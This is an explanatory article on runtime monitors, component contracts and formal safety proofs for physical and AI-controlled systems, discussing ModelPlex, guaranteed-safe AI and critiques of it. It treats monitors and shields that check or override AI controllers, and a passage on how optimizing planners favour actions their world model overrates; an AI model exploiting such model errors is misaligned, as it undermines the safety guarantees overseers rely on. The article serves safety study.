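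Widening the assumption usually weakens the guarantee. If the heater's contract allowed water to enter at 60 °C instead of 40 °C, it could only guarantee an outlet temperature of up to about 108 °C, which no longer rules out boiling at 1 bar. But narrow contracts leave the user more to check. If 20 components each have three assumptions that no other component's guarantee satisfies, the user has 60 conditions to check. The same conditions would exist without the contracts, but the user might not know about them.

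Finding people to write the contracts may be the hardest problem in practice. Braun and colleagues point out that every simulation model and every test case needs a well-defined contract, and that writing and managing these contracts takes training and good software. If a library had 1,000 components and each contract took half a day to write, one person would need more than two years, even without any new measurements. The maintainers of a free library may not have the time or money to do this for all its users. They could start with the components that engineers use most often and with limits already measured.

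## Can a running system detect that its model no longer applies?

The contracts for the pump, the heater and the water left three conditions to the user: enough voltage, cool enough water at the inlet, and a pressure of at least 1 bar. An engineer can confirm all three when the system starts, but a leak may lower the pressure a year later. A *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a stated condition while the real system operates, can detect the leak if a sensor measures the pressure.

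### From a recorded range to an alarm

A simple monitor repeatedly reads the influencing factors from sensors, compares them with the model's recorded validity range, and responds if a value lies outside it. It may warn an operator, switch to a model with a wider range, or put the system into a safe state, for example by turning the heater off.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for every condition they monitor. For the pressure in the heater, the entries could be:

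| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The water stays liquid because the pressure is at least 1 bar |
| Signal and update rate | A pressure sensor, read once per second |
| Threshold | 1.05 bar, because the sensor may read 0.05 bar too high |
| Response and deadline | Turn the heater off within 10 seconds |
| Authority | The plant operator finds the cause and restarts the heater |

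The physics determines how quickly a system must detect that its model no longer applies. Water at 90 °C boils at about 0.7 bar, so if a leak lowers the pressure by 0.02 bar per second, the water starts to boil 15 seconds after the pressure falls below 1 bar. A sensor that reports once a minute could miss the entire drop from 1 bar to boiling.

### Checking conditions and checking predictions

A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with measurements. Suppose 0.06 kilograms of water per second enter the 10-kilowatt heater at 20 °C. The model predicts that the water leaves at about 60 °C. If a technician has refilled the system with a mixture of water and antifreeze, which has a lower heat capacity of about 3,400 joules per kilogram per degree, the liquid leaves at about 69 °C. A range check doesn't detect the change, because the flow, pressure and temperatures are all within their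 limits and no contract mentions antifreeze. The 9-degree prediction error shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

A range check can also give a warning while the prediction is still accurate. This happens if the pressure falls to 0.8 bar while the water is at 60 °C, which is too cool to boil at that pressure.

Biglari and colleagues suggest that future work combine the two checks to interpret anomalies. A wrong prediction inside the validity range probably indicates a real fault, whereas one outside it may only mean that the model doesn't apply.

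Real measurements fluctuate, so a monitor also needs a threshold for how large a mismatch justifies an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats the model as a statistical hypothesis to be tested repeatedly as new data arrive. Repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 100 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is more than 99%. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of a false alarm over the entire run.

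The paper also points out that monitoring a single model learned from data is uninformative, because such a model is almost certainly not exactly right. If a model gives a 2% probability that a valve sticks in any one operation and the true figure is 2.1%, enough data will expose the difference, although few users would care. A robust model contains a range of probabilities, such as 1.5% to 2.5%, so an alarm means that no value in that range fits the data well.

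### Retuning a car suspension

A system can also leave the range engineers tuned it for while the underlying model remains valid. In the suspension study by Biglari and colleagues, optimising only for slow driving gives a soft spring with a stiffness of 12,000 newtons per metre, which is justified only at those speeds. When a second driver goes much faster, the monitor detects the change and starts a new optimisation, which gives a stiffness of 35,000 newtons per metre.

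The table shows the smoothing scores for these two springs and for a compromise. The last column is the average of the study's scores at all 13 simulated speeds.

| Spring stiffness | Score at 10 m/s | Score at 70 m/s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 N/m | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 22,000 N/m | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 35,000 N/m | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

A car that always used the best spring for its speed would average 0.70, only 0.02 more than one that kept the compromise spring. Biglari and colleagues acknowledge that a single spring would work and that they chose a simple example to illustrate a general method.

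The study gives the upper limit for the soft spring as 25 metres per second in one place and 45 in another. By its scores, the compromise starts to outperform the soft spring at about 25, but switching at 45 instead would worsen the score by at most 0.06. All these figures come from simulation, so differences of a few hundredths may be smaller than the model's error.

### Switching between models

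A monitor can let a system use a simple, fast model for as long as that model is good enough. Biglari and Denil explored this in their 2023 experience report on lane changes, where a car's computer must predict the positions of other cars in time to act. They had a detailed model that simulates the other cars' lane changes, and two simpler models. Of the simpler two, the "original" model includes each car's speed and acceleration, and the "approximate" model leaves out the acceleration.

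Designers build a decision tree in advance, and the car's computer follows it as the car drives. If the car ahead has its turn signal on, only the detailed model is valid. Otherwise, the computer chooses between the other two models.

To make that choice, the printed algorithm compares the results of both models and uses the approximate one if they lead to the same decision. But by then the computer has already run the original model, so it has saved no time. To save time, engineers have to work out in advance where the two models agree, as Biglari and Denil did in an earlier study.

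The report contains no measured computing times or prediction errors. Its only argument is that simpler models take less computation because they have fewer parameters. The difference between the two simpler models' predictions can, however, be calculated from their formulas. Leaving out an acceleration a changes the predicted position after t seconds by ½at². For an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the difference is 2 metres after 2 seconds and 18 metres after 6 seconds.

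The method also excludes models that are too slow to meet the deadline. If the turn signal is on and the detailed model is too slow, no valid model is left, and the car needs a cautious default such as staying in its lane.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

In all these examples, engineers have to decide which conditions to check. The ModelPlex method (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the conditions from a model that has already been proved safe. It works with *hybrid systems*, models that combine a controller's separate decisions with continuous physics. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a proof about such a model makes the real system safe only to the extent that the model is adequate.

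Take a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller sets the flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. At most τ seconds pass between two decisions:

```
controller:   −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / τ
physics:      dx/dt = f   and   x ≥ 0
```

The upper limit on f keeps the level from rising by more than m − x before the next decision. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, can therefore prove that the modelled tank never overflows.

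A real valve may stick, however. To detect such deviations, ModelPlex starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the present one. This is hard to evaluate quickly because it contains a differential equation and many possible choices of flow. The theorem prover replaces it, step by step, with simpler conditions that imply it. What remains is arithmetic that depends on the measurements:

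```
−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_old) / τ
x_new = x_old + f * t
x_old ≥ 0,   x_new ≥ 0,   0 ≤ t ≤ τ
```

Here t is the time between the two measurements. Every replacement comes with a proof, so the finished monitor is proved correct. If the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of successive measurements passes, the latest measured level is safe. This guarantee covers one run up to the latest measurement, whereas the original proof covers every run of the model.

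It would be simpler to monitor only whether x exceeds m, but that alarm would come after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex uses three monitors to react earlier:

| Monitor | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Model monitor | Does the latest measured change fit the model? |
| Controller monitor | Does the proved model allow the controller's new command? |
| Prediction monitor | Will the tank stay safe until the next decision, even if the flow deviates by a known maximum? |

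Suppose the maximum level is 1, the current level is 0.8 and the next decision is 2 seconds away. The controller monitor accepts an inflow of up to 0.1. But if a disturbance can add another 0.05, the level could reach 0.8 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.1. The prediction monitor therefore accepts an inflow of at most 0.05.

Mitsch and Platzer tested the first two monitors in a simulation. After 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an excessive inflow, and a fail-safe action drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a disturbance added 0.05 to the flow, so the level rose by 0.1 more than the model predicted. The controller's command was permissible, so only the model monitor detected the problem, at 14 seconds. The level was still low enough for the fail-safe action to prevent an overflow.

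In a real tank, the equation for x_new would almost never hold exactly, because sensors are imprecise. Engineers can include a known sensor error and disturbance in the model before they prove it safe. This prevents needless alarms, but the controller then has to fill the tank more cautiously.

### Robots, trains and cars

Later work has moved this method closer to real machines. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned verified models into executable controllers and monitors and evaluated them on robot hardware. The monitors can also supervise an unverified controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) explains how to check a car controller's commands without examining the controller's internals. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a train controller that learns to save time and energy, while a monitor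 overrides its acceleration if too little track remains for braking.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the approach to Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars. Ishii proved properties of a simplified car that steers towards a target point, and wrote a monitor by hand to check whether Autoware's behaviour fitted that model. The test used 163 driving tasks in two simulators, with the recordings divided into short windows that each followed the car towards one target. Ishii counted a target as reached if the car came within 0.2 metres of it and within 0.8 metres per second of the planned speed.

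| Result | Simple simulator | More detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Passed every check and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Passed every check but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Failed a check but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Failed a check and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

No car that passed every check missed its target in these or any other settings Ishii tried. When a check failed, the car missed the target in 84% of windows in the simple simulator and 90% in the other. However, 7 tasks in the first simulator and 19 in the second produced no recordings because planning or control failed, so the results leave out some of the worst runs. Ishii also ran the monitor after the simulations had ended, so they didn't test whether it could stop a car in time.

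### Combining uncertain monitors

Sometimes a monitor can only estimate how likely it is that an assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine several such estimates into one. They prove that a system is safe under explicit assumptions, then build a monitor for each assumption. They calibrate each monitor so that an assumption given 80% confidence holds in about 80% of cases. If safety requires two assumptions with confidences of 90% and 80%, the simplest combination is their product, 72%.

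The team simulated a weak car that must gather speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that must keep a pipeline within sonar range, both controlled by neural networks. For each system, one monitor estimated whether it was in a state covered by the proof, and another estimated whether its motion fitted the model. A stuck fin on the underwater vehicle, for example, would make its motion depart from the model.

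The table shows how well each method predicted safety, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.8 means that the method gives a randomly chosen safe case higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one 80% of the time.

| Method | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
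| Bayesian method | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Multiplying the two monitors' confidences did better than using either monitor alone. Averaging them can hide a failed assumption, because confidences of 1 and 0.1 average 0.55 but multiply to 0.1. The Bayesian method did best for the underwater vehicle, but it needs recordings of both monitors together, whereas multiplying lets separate teams develop the monitors.

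A method can rank cases well and still be overconfident. When the researchers grouped the predictions by confidence, the product overestimated the car's chance of safety by 0.18 in the worst group. More cautious calibration eliminated overestimates for the underwater vehicle but barely helped the car. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for the final decision on safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also cautions that calibration does not turn a threshold found by experiment into a formal guarantee.

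Ruchkin and colleagues also prove limits on the error of the combined confidence, but only for two monitors and only if the assumptions are roughly independent. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and both must hold, multiplying their probabilities gives 81%. If they always fail together, the true figure is 90%, so the product is too cautious. The error is more dangerous with two redundant sensors, where only one has to work, because assuming independence can overstate reliability. If each sensor works 90% of the time, independence implies that at least one works 99% of the time, but the true figure is only 90% if the same fault always disables both. The two identical navigation units on Ariane 5 failed because of the same fault.

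### Hidden quantities, late alarms and missing safe states

Some assumptions concern quantities that nobody measures. A monitor can sometimes infer these quantities, as the outlet temperature revealed the antifreeze. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors observe only partly. But a monitor can detect a hidden quantity only if it affects a measured one. If a little water boils at the heating element and condenses again before it reaches the outlet, the average temperature there may hardly change.

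An alarm can also come too late. Suppose a car's model assumes that the brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second squared, but on a wet road they can slow it by only 4. At 30 metres per second, the model predicts a stopping distance of 56 metres, but the actual distance is about 113. The model's predictions are accurate while the car cruises at constant speed, so the error appears only when the car brakes, perhaps with an obstacle 80 metres ahead. A rain sensor could give an earlier warning, provided someone had recorded that the model was valid only on dry roads.

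ModelPlex has a similar limit because it checks the system only when sensors take measurements. Mitsch and Platzer show that it can guarantee safety between measurements only if engineers know the largest possible deviation from the model. Without this bound, the monitor can still detect a deviation at the next measurement, but the tank may have overflowed by then.

Monitors can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists outdated readings, wrong thresholds and too many alerts among the causes. It recommends keeping critical protection on the machine itself in case a remote monitor becomes unavailable.

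Even a timely alarm helps only if the system can respond safely. A heater can switch off, but an aircraft in flight can't stop its engines and wait. On Ariane 5, shutting down the navigation units led to the loss of the rocket. In ModelPlex, the fail-safe action has its own proof, but that proof relies on the same model. If debris blocks the tank's outlet, the command to drain the tank has no effect. A fallback is safer if it depends on different assumptions from the model it replaces. An overflow pipe, for example, works without the outlet valve, the sensors or the controller.

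## What is a safety proof for an AI system worth if a component assumption fails?

Some researchers want proofs like the one for ModelPlex's water tank, but for AI systems that could do far more damage than an overflowing tank. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in such systems, because testers may never try the inputs that lead to harm. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches with three parts:

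- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect its environment.
- A *safety specification* describes which of those effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces checkable evidence, such as a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

For an AI system that controls a heater, the world model might describe the heater, the tank and the water, and the specification might limit the pressure. Without a world model, a verifier could show that the controller never sets the heater above 10 kilowatts, but not what that power does to the tank. If an engineer builds the world model from library components, the proof depends on every assumption in those components.

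### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if somebody built them successfully:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models written by humans |
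| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps some things it can't. A liquid-only model of water is not sound, because real water can turn into steam. A world model made of library components therefore reaches Level 3 at best, and only if experts have audited it. The paper places handwritten models at Level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with its own list. Level 5 has no world model, and a handwritten model belongs at Level 4 only if somebody has proved it sound.

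According to the paper, designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a world model must represent where each of its parts applies and how uncertain it is, and that people should be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts during operation. In their example of an automated car, monitors check the assumptions about driving conditions. If one fails, a backup system takes over that has fewer goals and assumes less about its surroundings.

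### From the model to the world

Let φ be the specification, x(t) the context of the real system at time t, and V the validity range of the world model for the quantities in φ. A proof carries over to the real system like this:

```
proved:    every run of the model satisfies φ
assumed:   x(t) ∈ V for every time t up to T
follows:   the real system satisfies φ up to T, within the tolerance
```

If the real system leaves V, the proof is still mathematically correct and the system may stay safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it to.

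The proof also has to allow for the model's tolerance. If the model's pressure can be 0.1 bar too low, an engineer who needs the real pressure to stay below 2 bar has to prove that the simulated pressure stays below 1.9 bar.

V is the validity range of the assembled model. Every component has to stay within its own validity range, and the connections between components must include every important interaction.

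### A proof without steam

Suppose, for example, that a sealed 100-litre tank is half full of water, with air above it, and can withstand 2 bar. Every 10 seconds, an AI controller decides whether to run a 10-kilowatt heater. It may run the heater only if the water is at or below 120 °C. The world model combines the heater, ideal-gas air, and the library's constant-property water, which cannot boil or evaporate.

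The tank starts at 20 °C and atmospheric pressure. In 10 seconds, the heater can warm the 50 kilograms of water by about half a degree, so the proof is short:

```
T ≤ 120 + 10 * 10,000 / (50 * 4,184)   ≈  120.5 °C
p = 1.013 * (T + 273.15) / 293.15      ≤  1.36 bar  <  2 bar
```

The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover steam. Real water evaporates into the air above it, and the vapour adds its own pressure:

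| Temperature | Pressure in the model | Pressure with vapour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 1.15 bar | 1.35 bar |
| 90 °C | 1.26 bar | 1.96 bar |
| 105 °C | 1.31 bar | 2.52 bar |
| 120 °C | 1.36 bar | 3.35 bar |

The real pressure passes 2 bar at about 91 °C, some 25 minutes after the heater starts. The water model's assertion does not fail at that point, because it allows temperatures up to 130 °C. Even the stricter assertion suggested earlier, which compares the pressure with the boiling pressure, would not fail until about 107 °C, because water evaporates long before it boils.

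For a user who tolerates a pressure error of 0.1 bar, the model's validity range ends at about 46 °C. Its water temperature predictions remain good far above that, so a monitor that compared only temperatures would miss the error. A pressure sensor would reveal an error of 0.1 bar after about 9 minutes, early enough to turn the heater off.

### Putting the range into the proof

Engineers can include the validity range in what they prove. For models based on fundamental physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also requiring in the specification that the system stay where the theory is known to be accurate. In the tank example, the violation goes unnoticed unless the engineer adds the condition T ≤ 46 °C to the specification. With that condition, the proof fails and the verifier rejects the controller, because the water exceeds 46 °C even in the model.

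A verifier can use a model to prove, without circular reasoning, that the real system stays within the model's validity range V, if the proof leaves a margin for the model's error. Suppose that V extends up to 46 °C, that the real and simulated temperatures differ by less than 1 degree inside V, and that the verifier proves the simulated temperature never exceeds 45 °C. The real temperature starts inside V and can't jump, so to leave V it would have to reach 46 °C while the model was still accurate to within 1 degree. The simulated temperature would then be above 45 °C, which the proof rules out.

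This argument works only for quantities in the model. The equations can't determine whether somebody will overfill the tank or replace the heater with a stronger one. Contracts can make other components responsible for some of these conditions, and monitors can check others, but the rest remain assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a probabilistic bound for cases where nobody can show that the system stays in the validity range V. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most q at each of n steps, a specification proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − q)^n. With one step every 10 seconds and a q of 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is 92% for a day, 55% for a week and 7% for 30 days.

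These are lower limits, and the real system may do much better, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Finding q is the harder problem. Engineers can estimate it for contexts like those they have tested, but an AI system may choose different ones.

### Optimizers and favourable errors

In model-based reinforcement learning, an AI system uses a model of its environment to plan or practise its actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey this and related research in *Towards Safe World Models*. They report that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and conclude that a model's accuracy alone doesn't show that decisions based on it are safe.

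A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a planner compares several actions that are equally good in reality. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The planner chooses the action with the best prediction:

| Actions compared | Average overestimate for the chosen action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
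| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but a more thorough search finds larger errors. The effect is weaker if some actions really are much better than the rest, because their real advantage then tends to determine the planner's choice.

Errors in a component model are usually systematic, and an optimizer can find those too. For example, the liquid-only model leaves out the latent heat of boiling at atmospheric pressure, so a planner that searches for ways to produce very hot water with little energy would tend to choose temperatures at which the model is wrong. The automated search that designed the high-pass filter had a similar weakness.

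If every predicted score in the validity range V is within ε of the true score, the action in V that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the best action in V, because the model may overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. The loss has no such limit outside V, so engineers who know V can restrict the search to it.

They can also make the planner more cautious where the model is uncertain. MOPO, a method that Wang and colleagues list among the defences, lowers the predicted reward more where the model's estimated uncertainty is higher. This helps only if the estimate is high where the model is wrong. The constant-property water model has no uncertainty estimate.

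An AI system can also change its surroundings without searching for errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to automated cars and become more aggressive around them, that record no longer reflects the conditions on the road. The paper advises designers to assume such changes will happen.

### World models written by language models

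Writing a world model by hand for every new situation takes too long, so researchers have begun asking language models to do it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithful the results are. Part of the study used nine simple games with known rules, for which the team had written reference models. Five language models each produced three versions of each game, 135 in total.

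Of the 135 generated models, 134 passed a mechanical audit that tested whether they ran and were consistent, for example whether their probabilities added up to 1. The team then compared each model with its reference over the first three steps of the game, ignoring differences in names and order, and found that only 28 matched exactly.

The comparison also gave the 134 generated models a mean F1 score of 0.366, where 1 is an exact match with the reference. F1 combines how much of the reference a generated model reproduces with how much of the generated model matches the reference.

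| Language model | Exact matches out of 27 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.17 |

In the games, the language models mostly added structure that didn't belong there. Claude Opus 5, all of whose models passed the audit, added bids that one game's description had explicitly ruled out, which expanded its model to 101 states. A planner using that model would search for strategies in a different game from the one described. An automated checklist of expected content didn't expose the problem, because all 135 game models passed it. In open-ended scenarios, four of the five language models tended to leave things out.

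The low scores partly reflect harmless choices. For example, a model that splits one state into two loses points even if both versions lead to the same decisions. The language models also ran with their reasoning mode off, and the study didn't measure whether the differences changed any plan or safety result. So it shows that passing a mechanical audit is weak evidence of a faithful model, but it doesn't show how often an unfaithful model would cause harm.

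The games are also much simpler than physical systems. Still, the tank model without vapour would pass a comparable audit, because its equations are consistent and it runs without errors.

Agreement with the reference varied more between games than between language models. Djaffal and colleagues think this is probably because some descriptions allow several reasonable world models. An engineer could therefore ask several language models for the same world model and examine where the results differ. This wouldn't reveal an omission that all the results shared, just as groups in the falling-ball contest overlooked assumptions that their members shared.

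### Cheaper proofs and the same experiments

Proving large programs correct has so far taken a great deal of work. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) argues that AI tools can change this.

Unlike a mathematical proof, a world model needs laboratory testing. A faster theorem prover doesn't shorten a year-long test of how a tank ages, and it can't show that water evaporates if the model's equations leave out vapour.

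Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proving scales up, so people will have to audit these carefully. She writes this in the revised plan for a £59 million programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, who led the programme before her, is now its technical adviser.

The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical domains, including the control of physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. ARIA therefore dropped a planned £18 million project to develop specialised AI and put more into tools for modelling and proof. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announced that ARIA had also abandoned a planned funding call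 for physical applications and would concentrate on cybersecurity.

By early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs based on clearly stated assumptions about possible attacks. A separate team will try to break each system. Theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* still aim to produce sound models of a wide range of domains. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann hopes to extend the work to physical systems as the tools mature.

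ARIA attributes the change to urgency and the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of physical modelling. But the change postpones the harder test of the original idea. Physical systems are harder to model than software because a program's source code describes most of what it does, while a drawing of a tank can't show everything that can happen inside it.

### Can a proof about a model guarantee anything about the world?

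In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that safety proofs for AI systems will provide strong guarantees any time soon. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified some of the lander's software, but their guarantee covered only errors in the program, not the success of the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

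*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof if that prediction is always true.

Suppose an engineer notices that the tank model omits vapour and revises it to let vapour add anything from 0 to 0.48 bar at temperatures up to 80 °C. If the controller keeps the water at or below 80 °C, the verifier can prove that the pressure never exceeds 1.70 bar. The engineer doesn't need to know how quickly the water evaporates, but the controller needs a lower temperature limit than it originally had.

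The corrected model still isn't sound, because it assumes that water has constant density. Water expands as it warms and squeezes the air above it, so the real pressure would reach about 1.72 bar. The margin below 2 bar is large enough to cover the error here. A conservative model accounts for effects that somebody has thought of, and may cover small unnoticed ones by luck.

A commenter on Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative. That is too pessimistic for a model of a tank, because an engineer who notices the missing expansion can easily add it. The objection is stronger for models of people, and another commenter asks Ammann how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a system is safe for a whole set of possible human behaviours. But if that set includes everything a person might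 do, such as blocking a safety valve, few useful systems can be proved safe.

Biology raises the same difficulty. Dickson argues that a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also considers such proposals far beyond the state of the art. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposal is only to prove that the machine can't make certain pathogens. That narrower proof requires a model of the machine but not of the human body, and it doesn't protect against pathogens that nobody has listed.

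Dickson also argues that engineers will rarely have good enough data on the starting conditions. Ammann replies that a proof can cover a range of conditions. For the tank, the engineer could prove that the pressure limit holds for every starting temperature from 10 to 30 °C. Dickson criticises supporters for promising a failure rate of zero, but Martínez Suñé answers that the approach only needs the probability of harm to stay below a limit, and that limit may be above zero.

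To handle errors that remain in the model, Ammann recommends a runtime monitor that switches to a more cautious controller when measurements deviate from predictions. Engineers could also prove safety for only a short time ahead. For example, before each 10-second decision, the verifier could check that turning the heater off afterwards would still keep the tank safe.

The proof's guarantee holds only while the system stays in V, and the monitor checks whether it still does. The commenter who rejects sound models welcomes monitors, but overlooks this condition when they say monitors would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

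The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but he expected major help with the whole approach only from AI far beyond human ability, if at all. He saw modelling and specification as greater obstacles than proofs. The results of Djaffal and colleagues fit that view, since nearly all the game models that AI wrote ran correctly but few matched the reference. Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticises, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions, partly because he expects AI to become much better at mathematics.

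Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is only partly true of models built from components. The tank's world model never stated that water doesn't evaporate. It simply had no term for evaporation, so a reader who didn't think of evaporation would have found nothing to question.

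Even a correct proof about an accurate model may not apply to the machine in use, because that machine may differ from the one modelled. Dickson asks how a user could know that the hardware matches the proof in every detail. If an installer fills the tank to 95% instead of half, the expanding water has much less air to compress, and the pressure at 80 °C rises to nearly 3 bar. Ammann's 2026 plan lists it as an open challenge to give people who rely on a proof good reason to believe that it applies to their system.
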